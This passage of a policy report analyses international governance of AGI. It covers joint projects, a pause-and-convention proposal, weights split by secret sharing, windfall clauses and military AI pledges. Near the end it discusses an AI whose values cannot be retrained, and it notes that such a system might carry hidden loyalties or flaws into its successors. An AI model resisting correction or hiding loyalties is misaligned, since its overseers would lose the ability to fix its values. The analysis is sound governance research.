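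Forethought is less concerned about excluding most of humanity. It argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while then including everyone else multiplies it by much less. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

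The first argument understates how many people would be excluded. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population. The other 91% would have no more say over a world government that excluded them than over a dictator. The survey gives a better reason for caution about a global vote. But Forethought's main argument is the practical one that the United States is very unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy to control AGI.

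### Slower than the technology

Intelsat's founders took two years to agree on temporary rules after Congress created COMSAT, which was unusually fast. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France whose members include the United States, China and Russia, shows that rivals can build something together, but it has taken much longer. American and Soviet leaders first discussed the idea in 1985, the members signed their agreement in 2006, and the reactor is still unfinished. If AI continues to speed up its own development, superintelligence could arrive before negotiators have agreed on voting rights.

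Supporters reply that governments can prepare before they are ready to sign an agreement. MacAskill suggests that America's allies form a coalition in advance, which would strengthen their bargaining position and reduce the number of parties negotiating. A detailed draft would also be useful if an accident or a sudden advance changed political opinion. The first steps Brundage proposes, such as more secure chips and data centres, are worth taking even if no joint project follows.

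The United States could also start a national project and admit other countries later. That would avoid the delay, but the American government would have less reason to share control as the project came closer to success. Its allies would therefore do better to negotiate while the United States still needs their chips, machines and researchers.

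## Deciding together when and how to deploy

After training a powerful AI system, a laboratory must still decide whether to keep it switched off, use it only for research, or let millions of people use it. Governments that cannot agree on who may build AGI might still agree on what its builders may do with it. But if the system gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, other countries may be unable to enforce that agreement.

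### Four kinds of deployment

Public release through a company's own servers is the easiest kind to reverse. The company keeps the model weights, so it can withdraw the model within minutes, although it cannot stop rivals from training on answers they have already collected. Withdrawal becomes harder once hospitals and banks depend on the model.

Use by governments and armies is harder to reverse. An army can switch off the AI that chooses its targets, but it may have dismissed the people who used to do that work, and its rivals may have built similar weapons in response.

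A laboratory can also use a system to build its successor. The laboratory can stop at any time, but its researchers will still know the better training methods the system found. If the system has hidden flaws, it may pass them on to its successor. This kind of deployment matters most in a race because it could start an intelligence explosion, and outsiders may not know it is happening.

Of the ways to share a model, handing over the weights is the hardest to reverse. A developer that publishes them cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Giving the weights to one ally is easier to reverse, but the model is then only as secure as the ally's computers.

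An agreement that covered only services for the public would therefore miss the kinds of deployment that are hardest to undo.

### A convention that meets at a threshold

Besides his plan for an international project, William MacAskill has proposed a convention to decide how to govern an intelligence explosion. Governments would define in advance the level of AI progress that marks the start of the explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide when the world had reached that level, using tests of AI ability, AI investment figures and economic statistics as guidelines.

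The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month at that point and to hold the convention during the pause. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights or otherwise act aggressively. MacAskill mainly has China and some European countries in mind. Their delegates would advise, but the United States would probably make the final decisions.

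The delegates would draft treaties on whether to restrict further development, how many actors should have superintelligence, and what safeguards a system needs before anyone deploys it. Other treaties would cover new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space and the oceans, the rights of digital beings, and ways to protect democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police.

The threshold has to come before one country is far more powerful than the rest, while others can still threaten to withhold equipment, steal model weights or even use nuclear weapons. It also has to come late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion may be near, and for AI to be able to help the delegates. The United States would lose little by pausing if it was well ahead. With the seven-month lead that Finke estimates, it would still be six months ahead after the pause, even if China kept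 working.

Experts might not agree on when the world has crossed the threshold. Even with inside access, METR could only estimate that Anthropic's acceleration was between roughly 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If the threshold had been a doubling, an honest panel could have decided either way on whether it had been crossed. Governments might also wait for an explosion that never comes and neglect dangers that build up gradually.

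One month is very short for so many treaties. In 1945, delegates took two months to finish the United Nations Charter, and started from a draft the major powers had prepared the year before. MacAskill expects a planned convention to encourage governments and researchers to start work early, and thinks the delegates could extend the pause. If an intelligence explosion took only weeks, even a prompt convention might meet too late.

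The United States could also ignore the treaties once it had become dominant. MacAskill replies that it might honour them anyway, or that the treaties could require an international project to carry out all further development. The second answer is much stronger, because the international project would take control of the AI before anyone had a decisive advantage. If the convention produced only written promises, the United States could resume development with its lead intact and break those promises later.

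### Joint tests, votes and keys

Governments could also decide together whether each system is safe enough to use. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty that would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. Countries could regulate systems with negligible risk as they liked. Systems with manageable risk would need a licence, which could require outside safety tests and strong protection for the model's weights. Only an international laboratory could develop and run systems at the third level, and nobody could build systems with an unacceptable risk until better safeguards existed.

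Under these rules, no country could take a dangerous system from the laboratory and run it alone. But governments would have to agree on how much risk is tolerable. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest looking to other industries for guidance, such as nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core typically must be below 1 in 10,000 per year. Nobody can yet estimate the danger from an AI system nearly that precisely.

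Under Forethought's draft treaty for an international project, deploying a model and releasing its weights are separate major decisions, so members would vote on each. Developers would first have to test the model extensively and ensure it could not help anyone create a biological weapon. The model would also have to be secure against theft by foreign states and against anyone trying to make it unsafe. That last condition would probably rule out publishing the weights of an AGI, since anyone could retrain them.

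A vote restrains a country only if the country cannot run the model without the others' consent, so the project would divide the encrypted weights among its founders. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret key.

In the simplest version, any two countries can unlock the weights. The key is a number equal to the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each country receives a different point on the line. A country learns nothing about the key from its own point, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. Any two countries can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. To require six countries, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

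This protection is much stronger than a promise, but a government could still seize a data centre while it was running the decrypted model. The other founders could then use their shut-off switches. If any leader could use a switch alone, that leader could also cut off AI services that hospitals in other countries depended on. If several leaders had to agree, they might act too late to stop a seizure.

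The United States could also train a replacement. If the original training run used all of the project's compute for three months, the half in America could repeat it in about six. The other members would have those six months to respond if they noticed the new run. Divided keys would therefore delay an American takeover, but only if the members introduced them before the project succeeded. China would have neither a key nor a switch, so it would have to trust the founders to restrain one another.

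### The windfall clause

Sharing the gains from AGI could make losing the race less frightening. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant share of any extremely large profits. In an example from Cass-Beggs and colleagues, the clause applies to profits above 1% of the world's economic output, which is more than $1 trillion a year. A company that signed such a clause would pay nothing unless its profits were far larger than those of any company in history.

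*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the 2013 race model. The paper is about companies, but the same calculation works for two countries. The winner gives away a share τ of its prize, and d measures how much the competitors dislike giving it away. At d = 0 they value the gift as much as keeping the money, and at d = 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster.

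The clause reduces enmity, e, to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is still its lead divided by enmity. In the earlier example of an American lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a windfall clause has these effects if d is 0.2:

| Share of the prize pledged | Enmity after the clause | American safety | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
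| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Even the leader gains, because a safer victory is worth more to it than the money it gives away. A pledge of about 65% is best for the United States, because a larger one costs more without making its AI any safer.

Competitors can also sign before they know who is ahead. Bova and colleagues' main example has two firms, a maximum capability, μ, of 2 and enmity of 0.5. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 23%. If both firms pledge the whole prize, the risk falls to zero, and both benefit from signing if d is below about 0.42. In a more dangerous race, with μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk without a clause is 67%, and both firms benefit from signing if d is below 0.83. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can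 keep its own prize while relying on the others' pledges.

#### Would the winner pay?

Bova and colleagues argue that firms would have little reason to leave the agreement after learning who was ahead, but their formulas suggest that the leader often would have a reason. In their main example, the leader turns out to be at least 0.5 ahead 56% of the time. With that lead, it would take every precaution even without a clause, so under the clause it would give up part of the prize and get nothing in return. A country with a decisive advantage would be in the same position.

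The results above also assume that the winner pays. If both countries think there is only a 50% chance that it will, a pledge of 65% has the same effect as a guaranteed gift of about 33%, and American safety rises only from 0.4 to 0.55. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner could become powerful enough to obstruct legal proceedings against it.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect countries to be more willing to accept and honour such commitments if they make them before the gains arrive. They are probably right about acceptance, because a country that doesn't know who will win can treat the pledge as insurance. But promising early does not make the consequences any worse for a winner that breaks its word.

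Money may also do little to ease the fear that drives governments to race. A share of the profits would hardly reassure a Chinese leader who expected the United States to take away China's independence.

#### What other countries would receive

Forethought's draft promises countries outside the project a fair share of newly valuable resources, in addition to the access, trade and profits described earlier. If the project earned $10 trillion a year and every UN member qualified for the 10% reserve, each country would get about $2.6 billion, plus about $60 for each of its people. That works out to roughly $63 per person in India and about $260,000 per person in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people.

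These payments would depend on whether the project's members judged an outside country to be in good standing. The draft requires a two-thirds majority for that decision and gives outside countries no vote. A country that had given up its own AGI programme could find it hard to object if the members later changed the terms.

### Limits on military use

Governments have found it fairly easy to reject the idea of AI launching nuclear weapons on its own. But as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out, they have not formally committed to ruling it out. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement was a political declaration rather than a treaty.

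According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen ruled out any major military operation without human involvement. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Both "major" and "involvement" need definitions. For example, an officer who has thirty seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by AI is involved but has little control.

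Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that military AI's effects depend more on how organisations use it than on what any one model can do. A rule about who gives the final order would not stop a president from relying on a false warning produced by AI. The centre is still hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so it thinks an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. An intelligence explosion would weaken that argument if armed forces used AI to speed up adoption.

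A pledge to keep humans in control is easier to believe than a promise to share profits, because keeping the pledge protects the country that made it. No government wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. But the pledge doesn't prevent domination, since a country with a decisive advantage could have a human approve every operation and still conquer its rival.

#### The United Nations decision on autonomous weapons

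On 21 November 2026 the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons asked a group of experts to draft an agreement on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the experts will work through 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make the text legally binding.

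The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover these weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty weakened their proposal during the final night to win over Russia and the United States. Delegates replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that either country can still veto binding rules.

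The new mandate goes a little further than the last one, under which the experts had to "consider and formulate" only elements of an agreement, according to a record from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that governments had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately.

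Løvold wants supporters to seek a treaty elsewhere. Governments did that with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. An agreement on autonomous weapons could likewise bind most of the world while leaving out the countries most likely to build AGI.

### Promises after a decisive advantage

A winner might keep some promises because it could easily afford to. If superintelligence made a country ten times richer, it could give away a tenth of its income and still be nine times as rich as before. MacAskill also argues that ideals, as well as national self-interest, influence political leaders, so they might honour a treaty that nobody could enforce.

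This makes promises of money more believable than promises of independence. Countries that remained independent could build their own superintelligence, which the winner might consider too dangerous to allow. A victorious United States would therefore have a strong reason to break its promise of independence, the promise that would matter most to China.

While countries still have bargaining power, they can protect themselves better by limiting what the winner can do. They could insist on payment in advance, data centres in several countries, and keys divided among them. These measures would still fail if the winner became able to replace everything the others controlled.

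The AI itself might offer longer-lasting protection. Under Forethought's draft, members would set limits on the AI's values, including a ban on loyalty to any single country or person. If this worked, the AI would refuse an order to help one country dominate the others, even once that country no longer feared outside threats.

But developers would first have to know how to give an AI such values reliably. They would also have to prove to other governments that it had no hidden loyalties and that nobody could retrain it. Protection against retraining could also make a badly written treaty permanent, because people could not correct a mistake in the AI's values even if every government agreed.
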